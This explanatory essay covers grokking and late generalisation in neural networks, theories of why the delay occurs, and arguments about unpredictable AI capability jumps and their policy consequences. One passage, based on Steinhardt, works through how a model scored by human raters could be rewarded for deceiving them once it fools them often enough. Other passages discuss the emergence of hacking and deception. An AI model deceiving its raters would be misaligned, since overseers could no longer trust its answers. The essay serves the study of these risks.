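# Why sudden late improvements in generalisation matter for the predictability and control of AI systems

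## What late generalisation is and what it is not

Grokking, or late generalisation, occurs in the training of some neural networks. The network gets its training examples almost perfectly right early on, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then starts to get those right too, often quite abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, taking the word from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. People have used grokking to argue that AI capabilities can appear without warning. If so, progress would be hard to forecast and AI systems would be hard to control, where control means both steering what a system learns in training and limiting what it does afterwards. The argument depends heavily on what "sudden" means, and people use the word for several different things.

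### How a network learns, and why people stopped it early

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program feeds the network examples with known answers, computes a continuous error score (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update is called an optimisation step, and a training run may take thousands or millions of them. The program periodically saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, which people can test later.

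A high score on the training examples proves little, because the network may simply have stored them. So engineers hold some examples back. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples the network trained on; test accuracy is the share on the examples held back. (Many papers say "validation accuracy". The difference doesn't matter here.)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example of why accuracy must be measured on both the training data and new examples. The task is addition on a clock with five hours, and the training set holds three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these sums and the general rule for addition both achieve perfect training accuracy, but only the rule gives the correct answer to 2 + 4, which is 1. Memorisation means fitting the training examples one by one, with no rule that covers new ones, while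 generalisation means performing correctly on examples outside the training data.

Test loss can also fall a lot without any change in test accuracy. Zhao describes a network whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Its test accuracy may still be zero, because some wrong answer still has a slightly higher probability.

Researchers traditionally expected training and test error to fall together at first and then diverge. Once a network had learned the general patterns in its data, it would begin to overfit, learning the quirks of its particular training examples, so training error would keep falling while test error rose. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the textbook picture behind overfitting as a U-shaped curve, in which a model with too little capacity misses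 the pattern and one with too much memorises the answers instead.

The remedy for overfitting was early stopping, which means ending the run when the test error starts to rise and keeping the best checkpoint. This saves computation and usually works. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still use training curves this way. But the method assumes that the model won't generalise better later, which is false for a run that groks.

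### Two curves that part and meet

When Power and colleagues trained a small network on division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps. Test accuracy improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

Zhao defines grokking using an accuracy threshold, say 95%. Let t_train be the step at which training accuracy first reaches the threshold, and t_test the step at which test accuracy does. A run groks when both accuracies end up near perfect and t_test is far larger than t_train. The ratio t_test / t_train measures the delay, and for the division run it is a thousand or more. The exact figure depends on the threshold, so a ratio reported without its threshold means little.

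No one has set a minimum for the ratio. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that the definition isn't strict and that researchers treat a case as more grokking-like when the gap is longer, training accuracy is near perfect rather than middling, and test accuracy rises more steeply. Zhao warns against using the word for every late improvement in a test curve. A run isn't grokking if test accuracy rises gradually alongside training accuracy.

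The long delay before generalisation is real, but the rise that follows looks steeper than it is because charts of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis. Such an axis is used because the delay can span several orders of magnitude, but it makes the stretch from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 no wider than the stretch from 100 to 1,000. On a linear axis, the interval between the first signs of generalisation and near-perfect accuracy in the division run takes up about nine tenths of the chart.

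### Sudden along which axis?

A plot of grokking in the strict sense shows one network's performance over training time. The network's size and data stay fixed, and only its weights change at each step. Anyone who saves checkpoints during training can test each one.

A different kind of jump appears when generalisation is plotted against the amount of training data, where each point is a separate network trained from scratch. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea of a critical dataset size, which comes from earlier research on grokking. Below that size, the network memorises its examples and never generalises, however long it trains. Well above it, the network memorises first and generalises later. Close to it, the network ends up somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

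The explanation involves circuits, the parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation, and weight decay, a training technique that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. A circuit that memorises examples needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a circuit that computes the underlying rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Beyond some number of examples, the rule circuit needs smaller weights than the memorising circuit, so weight decay favours it.

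When performance is plotted against model size instead of training time, a jump is a difference between networks that developers built and trained separately, perhaps years apart. The term "emergent abilities" is usually used in this setting, for skills that larger models have and that people did not expect from the scores of smaller ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also classes grokking as emergence, but notes that it depends on the training process and not on scale.

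Confusing sudden improvements during training with sudden improvements as models get larger leads to bad inferences. The first are a reason to worry about when a run ended and which checkpoint the evaluators tested, while the second are a reason to worry about predicting next year's model from this year's. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, so a chart of a tiny network grokking division can't by itself show that larger language models will surprise their developers.

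The causes may still overlap. Huang and colleagues found that the critical dataset size falls as networks grow. In their experiments on modular addition, the larger networks generalised from about 3,000 examples, while the smaller ones needed 4,000. With 3,500 examples, a modest increase in size could therefore carry a network across the threshold, and on a chart of performance against model size this would look like a new ability appearing suddenly.

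### Double descent and the case for a single explanation

Like grokking, double descent does not fit the U-shaped picture, because test error falls, rises and then falls again. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, distinguish a model-wise version, which appears across networks of increasing size, from an epoch-wise version, which appears within one training run (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The model-wise peak in test error usually occurs near the size at which a network can only just fit all its training examples.

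Double descent and grokking look much more alike in plots of test loss than in plots of accuracy. In accuracy, a network in double descent starts out reasonably good on new examples, gets worse and then recovers, whereas a grokking network stays near chance until late. But in the division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before beginning its second descent. An engineer using early stopping on that curve would have ended training after about a hundred steps.

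Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that the two share one learning dynamic. On their account a network picks up several "patterns", meaning ways of getting answers right, and picks them up at different speeds. A heuristic comes quickly and works on new examples as far as it goes. An overfitting pattern comes a little later and works on almost nothing new. A third pattern comes slowly, generalises well, and is the one that the training procedure ultimately favours. Each follows an S-shaped curve:

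pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that pattern i gets a training example right at time t, γᵢ is the highest level it can reach, αᵢ its speed and bᵢ the moment of its steepest rise. A training example counts as correct if any pattern handles it, so

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

To calculate test accuracy, the model also gives each pattern a score between 0 and 1 for how well it generalises. When several patterns handle an example, the model averages their scores. If the favoured pattern is among them, the model uses only that pattern's score.

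Some made-up round numbers illustrate the equations. Suppose the heuristic covers 60% of examples and generalises perfectly, the overfitting pattern covers all examples but doesn't generalise at all, and the slow pattern eventually covers all examples and generalises perfectly. Test accuracy first climbs to 60%, then drops to 30% when the overfitting pattern arrives, because the two patterns' accuracies are averaged. It then climbs to 100% as the slow pattern develops, which completes the double descent curve. Without the heuristic, the result is grokking. Training accuracy reaches 100% as soon as the overfitting pattern is in place, while test accuracy stays at zero until it rises along the slow pattern's S-curve. If the slow pattern were not favoured over the overfitting one, final test accuracy in this second case would stall at 50%.

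The model's ability to reproduce both curves is weak evidence for the account, because it has four adjustable numbers per pattern, twelve in all, and twelve free numbers can produce many different curves. Better evidence comes from two things the account predicted. If double descent occurs across model sizes, grokking should too, and Davies and colleagues found that it does. With training length held fixed, test loss on modular division dipped, rose and fell again as they widened the network. They also found a small early bump in test accuracy, which they trace to a quick heuristic that zero divided by anything is zero. The bump is visible in the original 2022 chart, but nobody had remarked on it.

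Kubo and colleagues later objected that differences in learning speed can't explain why a network that has fitted wrong labels perfectly still does well on new data, and they see no consensus on the mechanism when the data are noisy. Chou and colleagues compared grokking and double descent by separating a network's internal representation of its inputs from the final layer that turns the representation into answers. In grokking, the representation improved gradually, well before test accuracy changed. In their double-descent example, it got worse for a while. The double descent vanished when they removed the deliberately wrong labels from the training data, whereas the modular sums on which networks grok have no wrong labels.

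Huang and colleagues offer a rival account that unifies grokking and double descent, based on the relative efficiency of memorising and generalising circuits rather than on speed. With limited data, a very small network can't memorise everything and partly generalises, a mid-sized one memorises everything and stops there, and a large one memorises and then groks. Final test accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again with size. Both accounts could be partly right. Davies and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis, which still seems right, because there is good evidence that grokking and double descent resemble each other but not that they share a single mechanism.

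### A finished model does not grok

*Understanding Grokking*, a Paul, Weiss podcast episode for listeners in law and compliance, misreads late generalisation throughout, in a way that matters a great deal for anyone who has to approve an AI system. Katherine Forrest warns in it that a model's weights may keep changing after somebody has tested it, and that the model "will continue on its own to change" them.

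Late generalisation happens during training, so an ordinary model will not suddenly generalise after it is deployed. Its weights change only in optimisation steps, in which a training program computes the model's error on examples and updates the weights. These steps stop when the developer ends the training run. Answering questions uses the weights but does not change them, so a model that has memorised its training data without learning a rule will not learn one later unless training resumes.

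The confusion probably comes from the phrase "after training appears complete", which can mean that the network fits its training data or that the training run has ended. In grokking, the network already fits the training data, but the run continues. Zhao attributes the late change to this continued optimisation. The error on the training examples is close to zero, but weight decay can keep changing the weights, and the network drifts from one solution that fits the data to another. The network may well change while the training program is still running, but a saved copy of it will not.

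A finished model can grok only if someone trains it further. Fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of examples, counts. So does running a product that updates its weights from use, because the developer has chosen to leave training switched on. A chatbot may also behave differently from one week to the next because its operator has changed its instructions or replaced it with a newer model under the same name, but neither change involves a frozen network learning by itself.

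Only the most practical part of the Paul, Weiss advice still holds, which is to check that the model being shipped is the model that was tested. Developers often keep training after they test a checkpoint. If they tested the checkpoint from step 50,000 and shipped the one from step 500,000, the certificate applies to a different set of weights. In a run that groks, the two checkpoints can have identical training accuracy but very different accuracy on new examples. A compliance officer should therefore ask which checkpoint the testers used, whether the shipped file matches it exactly, and whether anyone has fine-tuned it since. If anyone has, the model needs testing again.

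## The argument that sudden improvements make AI unpredictable

Grokking happens only during training, so worries about late generalisation must concern models that are still being trained or have not been built yet. The argument is roughly that a system can become much better at something with no warning in its test scores, and that nobody can tell in advance when this will happen or which ability will appear. Proponents add that some of these abilities will be dangerous and that the people responsible for safeguards will find out too late. Researchers were making this argument by 2021 and policymakers were hearing it soon after, though most versions rely less on grokking than one might expect.

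### Steinhardt's four shifts

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an influential early version of this argument in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022). He draws on the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that "more is different". For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed tightly together starts a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp.

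He finds four such shifts in the history of machine learning. First, cheap storage made it practical to learn from data at all. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Faster hardware and bigger datasets then let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods. Next, OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to do so. The fourth shift is grokking, where Steinhardt argues that even a single model can change qualitatively if its developers train it for longer.

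Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending current trends. Steinhardt dates his four shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, with a shorter gap each time. Extending that pattern implies that other trends will break more and more often, which is why he calls pure trend extrapolation "self-defeating".

This is clever, but four data points are weak evidence, especially when the person making the argument picked them. Steinhardt admits in a footnote that the list probably suffers from selection bias and recency effects. He predicts that a carefully curated list would support his argument, and offers to bet that there will be more phase transitions.

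The dates are also a problem, because Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2021, but nothing suggests that networks became able to grok that year. The shifts also differ in kind, since cheap storage and fast hardware changed which methods a whole field could use over many years, while grokking happens inside one small network. Grokking does illustrate the danger of extrapolation well, because extending the flat part of the test-accuracy curve would have given a badly wrong prediction.

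Steinhardt had contrasted extrapolation, which he calls the Engineering worldview, with a Philosophy worldview that relies more on thought experiments about very advanced systems. A reader also objected in the comments that all his evidence for sudden shifts came from Engineering. The reader argued that this evidence showed at most that such shifts are hard to predict, and gave no reason to think philosophers would predict them better. Steinhardt replied that he had not claimed either worldview was superior. He thought the default in machine learning was about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy. He would advocate something closer to 50–50, and put himself at 70–30 because he loves data.

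The reader seems to be right about what the evidence shows, and the reply doesn't really dispute it. The remaining argument is that people have often failed to see these shifts coming. That is a good reason for humility, but somebody with better measurements might have predicted them. Steinhardt himself still sees value in data, and says that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far.

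### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A month later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic made a more careful version of the argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that extrapolation works very well for a model's loss but badly for other quantities. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict loss from a model's size, its data and the computation used to train it, hold with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. Performance on particular tasks is far less regular. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the model with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80% right.

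A language model's average loss can fall smoothly while its performance on individual tasks jumps, because the loss is averaged over a huge variety of text and any one task is a tiny slice of that text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that the answers to sums account for one word in 100,000, and that the loss on those words drops from 5 to almost nothing as the model learns to add. Its average loss would fall by only 0.00005, which is too little to notice on a chart.

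Ganguli and colleagues think this combination also explains why companies keep building models whose abilities they can't predict. Scaling laws "de-risk" the investment because a developer can calculate how much a lower loss will cost, and lower loss tends to improve performance across many tasks, which makes the average return fairly predictable too. The developer can therefore justify the spending without knowing which abilities will appear, and learns about the consequences afterwards.

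The evidence for abruptness is weaker than it looks from the addition figures. The model that scored 80% was more than thirteen times larger than the one that scored 8%, with no model in between, so performance may have jumped at a particular size or climbed steadily between the two. Ganguli and colleagues also cite Google models that write computer programs, where the two sizes are closer together. Doubling the size from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of working programs from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Progress did accelerate, but most of the larger model's programs still failed.

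One of their experiments shows that an ability can be unexpected without being sudden. They asked language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, though they think nobody should use such models for this. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Accuracy rose with model size, approaching the COMPAS figure. Nobody would have known about the ability until someone thought to test for it. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, likewise treats suddenness and unpredictability as separate parts of the usual claim about emergence, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating them.

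Ganguli and colleagues mention grokking only in a footnote, as similar behaviour during the training of a single model, and their argument does not depend on it.

### How the argument reached policymakers

In September 2022 Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a short memo based on the paper, presented the argument to policymakers and listed a better understanding of abrupt jumps among the areas worth working on. The idea soon reached a wider public. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* quotes an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 tech leaders, that called for a six-month pause in the race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

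*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for new rules on the basis of this worry. It concerns "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper's "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" is that such abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. A rule that covers AI only in particular settings, such as policing or power stations, would then miss a dangerous ability that appears elsewhere. Finding the ability later doesn't help much if the developer has already published the model's weights or someone has stolen them.

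Sudden gains with scale are only part of this problem. Anderljung and colleagues point out that no one can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and that people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable, for example by telling it to reason step by step or giving it a search engine. Both would lead to surprises even if every ability grew smoothly with scale. So their case for testing models before release would still hold if the evidence for sudden jumps turned out to be poor.

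The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024), a March briefing for policymakers from a Washington advocacy group, mentions grokking by name. It fairly describes grokking as a system's move from solving only the problems it can see to finding a general method for all similar problems. It lists grokking, though, among abilities that may emerge when developers add parameters, data and computation. This isn't strictly wrong, since longer training does use more computation, but a reader would conclude that models grok because they get bigger. In the original experiment, the network's size and data stayed fixed. The briefing concludes that policymakers should assume more advanced systems will have new kinds of abilities, including dangerous ones.

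The main analogy is water, which stays in its container as it warms, then turns to gas and escapes once it passes the boiling point. This is an odd analogy for a warning about surprise, because anyone with a thermometer can predict boiling, even though it is abrupt.

*Grokking and emergent capabilities in deep learning* has the strongest wording, calling such jumps "both unpredictable and uncontrollable". It is the abstract of an invited talk by Andrey Gromov, of the University of Maryland, at the American Physical Society's March 2024 meeting. Gromov applies the phrase to sharp gains from more data or computation, and gives "emergent capabilities" and "grokking" as two names for the same effect. He then promises to explain the effect with a few simple models, built from networks that learn mathematical operations. Explaining a jump in a simple model is a step towards predicting it, so the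 phrase is best read as a description of the puzzle and not as a finding.

"Uncontrollable" is plainly too strong for small networks, since an experimenter can prevent grokking by keeping the training set below the critical dataset size.

### The argument in five premises

No single source sets out every step. Put together, they amount to this:

1. An ability can jump while the scores that people are watching stay flat.
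2. Nobody can foresee the jump.
3. Frontier systems learn in this way.
4. Dangerous or strategic abilities can arrive in this way.
5. Safeguards depend on foresight.

If all five hold, a dangerous ability could arrive in a frontier system before anyone has prepared for it.

Premise 1 is only a claim that something can happen, so one clear example is enough to establish it, and the division run is one. The words "that people are watching" matter, though, because test loss was rising while test accuracy stayed almost flat.

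Premise 2 is much harder to establish because it requires that no measurement or theory would have given warning. Past surprises support it only weakly, since the people who were surprised may have been measuring the wrong quantity. Better evidence would come from measurements inside networks, theories that predict the length of the delay, and forecasts recorded before the results were known. A method that reliably predicted jumps would refute the premise for the cases it covered.

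Only the training records of large models can settle premise 3, because developers train language models under very different conditions from those in the small-network experiments. The evidence must also concern the same kind of jump as premise 1, so someone who bases premise 1 on grokking can't support premise 3 with charts that compare models of different sizes.

The evidence relevant to premise 4 is about systems that pursue goals, namely programs that play games, trade in markets or learn to please human supervisors. The sudden gains that started the debate were in harmless abilities such as addition, and Ganguli and colleagues call their own examples "relatively anodyne". Inferring danger from these examples is an extrapolation. Steinhardt (2021) had already made it in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, citing the grokking work and naming hacking as an ability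 that might appear too quickly for anyone to respond. He also expected deception to emerge as systems got better at strategic planning.

*Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a newsletter letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, disputes this argument. It claims that most abilities develop slowly, so if AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, we will see it coming well in advance. The letter opens with the example of the writer's two children, who try to mislead him during hide-and-seek and do it very badly. The claim may be true of children, who try to deceive long before they are good at it. Whether it holds for AI depends on whether training lets a system practise deception while it is still bad at it.

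Premise 5 is about institutions. Steinhardt estimated in 2021 that new AI abilities take between six months and five years to go from emerging to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. Testing can't fully make up for this delay. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of checking whether a model can lie. A hundred honest answers prove only that the model didn't lie in those tests, though a single lie would be strong evidence that it can. The think tank concludes that safety regimes that rely on tests for specific abilities are not sufficient.

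But safeguards differ in how much foresight they need. A rule triggered by a capability threshold fails if nobody notices that a model has crossed it. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend monitoring released models and keeping the ability to withdraw them quickly, which would still help after a surprise. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on current policy, and policymakers can make it less true.

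### Why a sudden jump can still be foreseeable

Premise 1 can be true while premise 2 is false. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but the probability that she clears the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A coach who records only successes and failures sees a sudden breakthrough, but could have estimated its timing weeks ahead by measuring the height of each jump.

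In a neural network, the counterpart of the athlete's height would be a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network that changes smoothly before the visible jump and helps cause it. If researchers can find one in time, the ability will no longer surprise them, even though it still appears suddenly on the usual score.

It is hard to find a measure that predicts a sudden improvement before it happens. Windows on Theory explains that many useful tasks require several steps to go right in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of k steps with probability pᵏ. For ten steps, 50% reliability per step gives a success rate of about 0.1%, 90% gives 35%, and 99% gives 90%. Someone who knows the steps can measure p and calculate the success rate for the whole task. But people often don't know how to break a complex task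 into predictable parts before something has solved it. Similarly, Anderljung and colleagues note that it isn't obvious whether a wrong answer to a maths question is "less wrong" for being numerically close or for containing only one mistaken operation, and the two choices would lead to different forecasts.

Steinhardt later became more optimistic about prediction. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* he offers two rules of thumb. The first is that an ability current models lack will probably emerge if it would lower training loss. The second is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. He concludes that people can predict emergent risks concretely in at least some cases. The rules fit many past examples, though he was working backwards from known results. Neither rule predicts when an ability will appear, so they are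 more useful for identifying which abilities to look for.

His treatment of deception does produce a number. Suppose that human raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that fools the rater gets 6.5, and one that the rater catches gets 1. If p is the chance of fooling the rater, deception earns on average

6.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p

This exceeds 6 only when p is above 5/5.5, or about 91%. A model that could fool raters 90% of the time would do better to answer honestly, but at 92% it would do better to deceive them. So a small, smooth gain in skill could change training from rewarding honesty to rewarding deception. Steinhardt adds that the real change would be more gradual, because some questions make deception easier than others.

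This is a direct reply to the hide-and-seek story, because training under these scores penalises clumsy attempts at deception, so the early failures that would serve as a warning may never appear. Anyone who knows the scoring scheme can still calculate the 91% threshold before any deception occurs. But they can't tell from ordinary use how close a model is to it, because a model's honest answers don't show how well it could deceive. To find out, they would have to get the model to try to deceive raters under test conditions and count how often it succeeded.

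## Small-network experiments and the theory of the delay

Small networks are best for testing the claim that nobody can foresee a jump in generalisation. Researchers can train hundreds of them, change one setting at a time and check whether the delay changes as a theory predicts. They also know in advance what rule the network has to learn, which is rare for more useful tasks.

### Filling in a table

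Power and colleagues gave their networks part of the answer table for an operation, such as division modulo 97, and had them fill in the rest. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since division by zero has no answer, and the network trained on a random half of them.

The numbers appeared as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 12 comes after 11, so the network had to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone. It was a small transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

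In the division run, test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up with training accuracy. Power and colleagues had switched off weight decay for this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay and ended after 100,000 steps. With that limit, the division run would have ended just as the network was starting to generalise, and anyone reading the log would have concluded that the network had only memorised the training data. The run shows that a very long delay is possible, but it is a poor guide to typical delays.

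The experiments covered a dozen operations. Networks tended to need less data to learn symmetric operations, where swapping the two inputs leaves the answer unchanged, than similar ones without that symmetry. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, which makes sense because their tables are almost identical once the symbols are relabelled. So the amount of data a network needs seems to depend on the operation's structure and not on how hard it looks to a person.

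The networks never generalised on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even when given 95% of the table. The formula determines every entry in the table, but the networks didn't learn that rule in the steps allowed, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have with much longer training.

### Less data, longer delay

The best measurements of how data affects the delay come from a different table. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and each entry gives the single reordering that results from doing one and then another, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. When the training set held roughly 25–30% of them, removing 1% of the table (144 entries) from it raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

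These increases compound, so removing five percentage points multiplies the time by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. A network that took 50,000 steps with 30% of the table would take roughly 270,000 to 380,000 with 25%.

Training accuracy did not show this. Networks still reached 99% on their training examples within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, if anything a little sooner with less data, presumably because there was less to memorise. Someone watching only the training curve would think that the smaller dataset had made the task easier.

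With ample data, the training and test curves rise more or less together, with no surprising delay. The long delays occur in a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, just above the minimum at which the network generalises at all. Within that range, a forecaster could estimate the delay without a theory by timing a few networks trained on 30%, 29% and 28% of the table and extending the curve to 25%.

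Adding weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. Two prominent theories of the delay also rely on weight decay.

### Shrinking weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the overall size of the network's weights, measured by the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). For each norm, they found the weights with the lowest training loss and then measured the network's test loss with those weights.

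Training loss is high when the weights are too small, but falls to almost zero once their norm reaches a certain value and stays there as the norm grows. Test loss is lowest at an intermediate norm, called w_c, and rises on either side. A network with oversized weights can therefore fit its training data perfectly and do badly on new data.

Suppose a network starts out with a norm w₀ that is well above w_c. It quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training examples. The training loss is then almost flat, so it barely pushes the weights in any direction, and the main remaining force is weight decay. This shrinks the weights by a constant percentage over time:

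w(t) = w₀ · e^(−γt)

Here γ is the strength of the weight decay, and t is training time. The network generalises when its norm gets down to w_c, so setting w(t) = w_c and solving for t gives

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. The starting size of the weights matters less, because the delay grows only with its logarithm. A network whose weights start 20 times too large has a delay only 30% longer than one whose weights start 10 times too large.

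Liu and colleagues tested the formula on a small network that had to imitate another one from 100 examples. When they started it with weights twice the usual size, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and sooner with more. The time to fit the training examples didn't depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. When they started the network with weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly whatever the weight decay.

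They then produced grokking on more ordinary data by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set. One network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images instead of the usual 60,000. Another judged whether film reviews were positive, starting with weights six times the usual size. It fitted its training reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, though the improvement wasn't sharp. A third predicted a property of molecules.

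This shows that grokking isn't limited to arithmetic. But the review and molecule networks didn't grok with standard starting weights, and Liu and colleagues admit that their method seems a bit artificial. People who train networks normally choose starting weights that avoid grokking. Liu and colleagues also almost eliminated grokking on arithmetic by holding the weight norm at a small value throughout training.

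They argue that arithmetic groks without any such tampering because a network's internal representation of its inputs matters much more there than in image recognition. With a poor representation, a digit recogniser might still get 95% of new images right, but a network doing modular addition can only guess. The addition network's weights also grow a lot while it memorises, so they end up too large even if they started at a normal size.

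The formula has an obvious difficulty with the most famous example of grokking, the division run. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in that run, and when γ is zero the formula gives an infinite delay. Liu and colleagues allow for this by noting that training can favour smaller weights even without weight decay. That may be true, but a forecaster would need to know the strength of this effect, which the formula doesn't give.

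### A cheaper circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, also rely on weight decay but are more specific about what it acts on. The critical dataset size comes from their theory. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights.

On their account, grokking needs a circuit that memorises and a circuit that generalises, where the generalising one is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first and gets the training examples right. The network keeps changing after that, because greater confidence in its correct answers still lowers the loss. Greater confidence requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training favours the more efficient circuit, which can produce the same confidence with smaller weights. The generalising circuit slowly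 strengthens, the memorising one weakens, and test accuracy rises.

To check this reasoning, Varma and colleagues built a toy model in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits and training adjusts only how much each contributes to the output. The model grokked, but test loss never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, and the delay disappeared when they made both equally quick to learn. This is a fairly weak test, since they built the ingredients into the model, but it does show that those ingredients are enough to produce the curves.

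Varma and colleagues' predictions about real networks are much better evidence. One was that a network could lose its ability to generalise, which they call ungrokking. They took networks that had mastered addition modulo 113 and continued training them on a small subset of the addition table. If the subset is below the critical size, memorising it takes smaller weights than computing the rule, so the network should go back to memorising. The networks did, and their test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. As they had also predicted, the fall was sharp around the critical size, and final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

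This differs from the usual kind of forgetting, in which networks lose old skills when they train on something new, because the subset contained only examples that the networks had already seen and got right. Late generalisation is therefore reversible, at least in these networks. A developer could undo it without noticing by continuing to train on too little data, because training accuracy would stay perfect.

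The other prediction concerned datasets close to the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. The network might settle on a mixture of the two, with middling test accuracy, which the researchers call semi-grokking. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes, from 1,500 to 2,050 sums out of a possible 12,769. At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly semi-grokked, and one example ended at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, so late generalisation doesn't always come in a single jump.

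Semi-grokking supports the theory less than ungrokking does. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory didn't strictly imply semi-grokking, because training might instead have led to one circuit or the other. Finding no semi-grokking in any of the 200 networks would therefore not have refuted the theory.

They also acknowledge that the theory depends on weight decay, although grokking can occur without it. They suspect that ordinary training also mildly favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay, which would explain why grokking gets slower but doesn't vanish when weight decay is absent. They can't explain why generalising circuits are slower to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as data become scarce. The theory is therefore good at predicting which circuit the network will end up using, but much less good at predicting when the change will happen.

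### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a counterexample to the idea that shrinking weights cause grokking. They trained a small network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using the simplest training method and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising.

Their own explanation concerns features, which are the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input before producing an answer. Before training, the features are random. A network with a great many weights can change its answers a lot while moving each weight only a little, and in that case the features hardly change. The network merely learns a new way of combining the random features that it started with. Researchers call this lazy training. For a network f with starting weights w₀ and current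 weights w, it means that the straight-line approximation

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

holds for every input x, where ∇f(w₀, x) measures how sensitive the answer is to each weight at the start.

If the random features suit the task, the network generalises straight away. Otherwise, it can still find a combination of them that fits the training examples but doesn't work on new ones. As training continues, the weights move so far that the approximation no longer holds. The features then begin to adapt to the task, which researchers call rich training, and test loss falls. Grokking is the delay between fitting the training examples and this fall in test loss.

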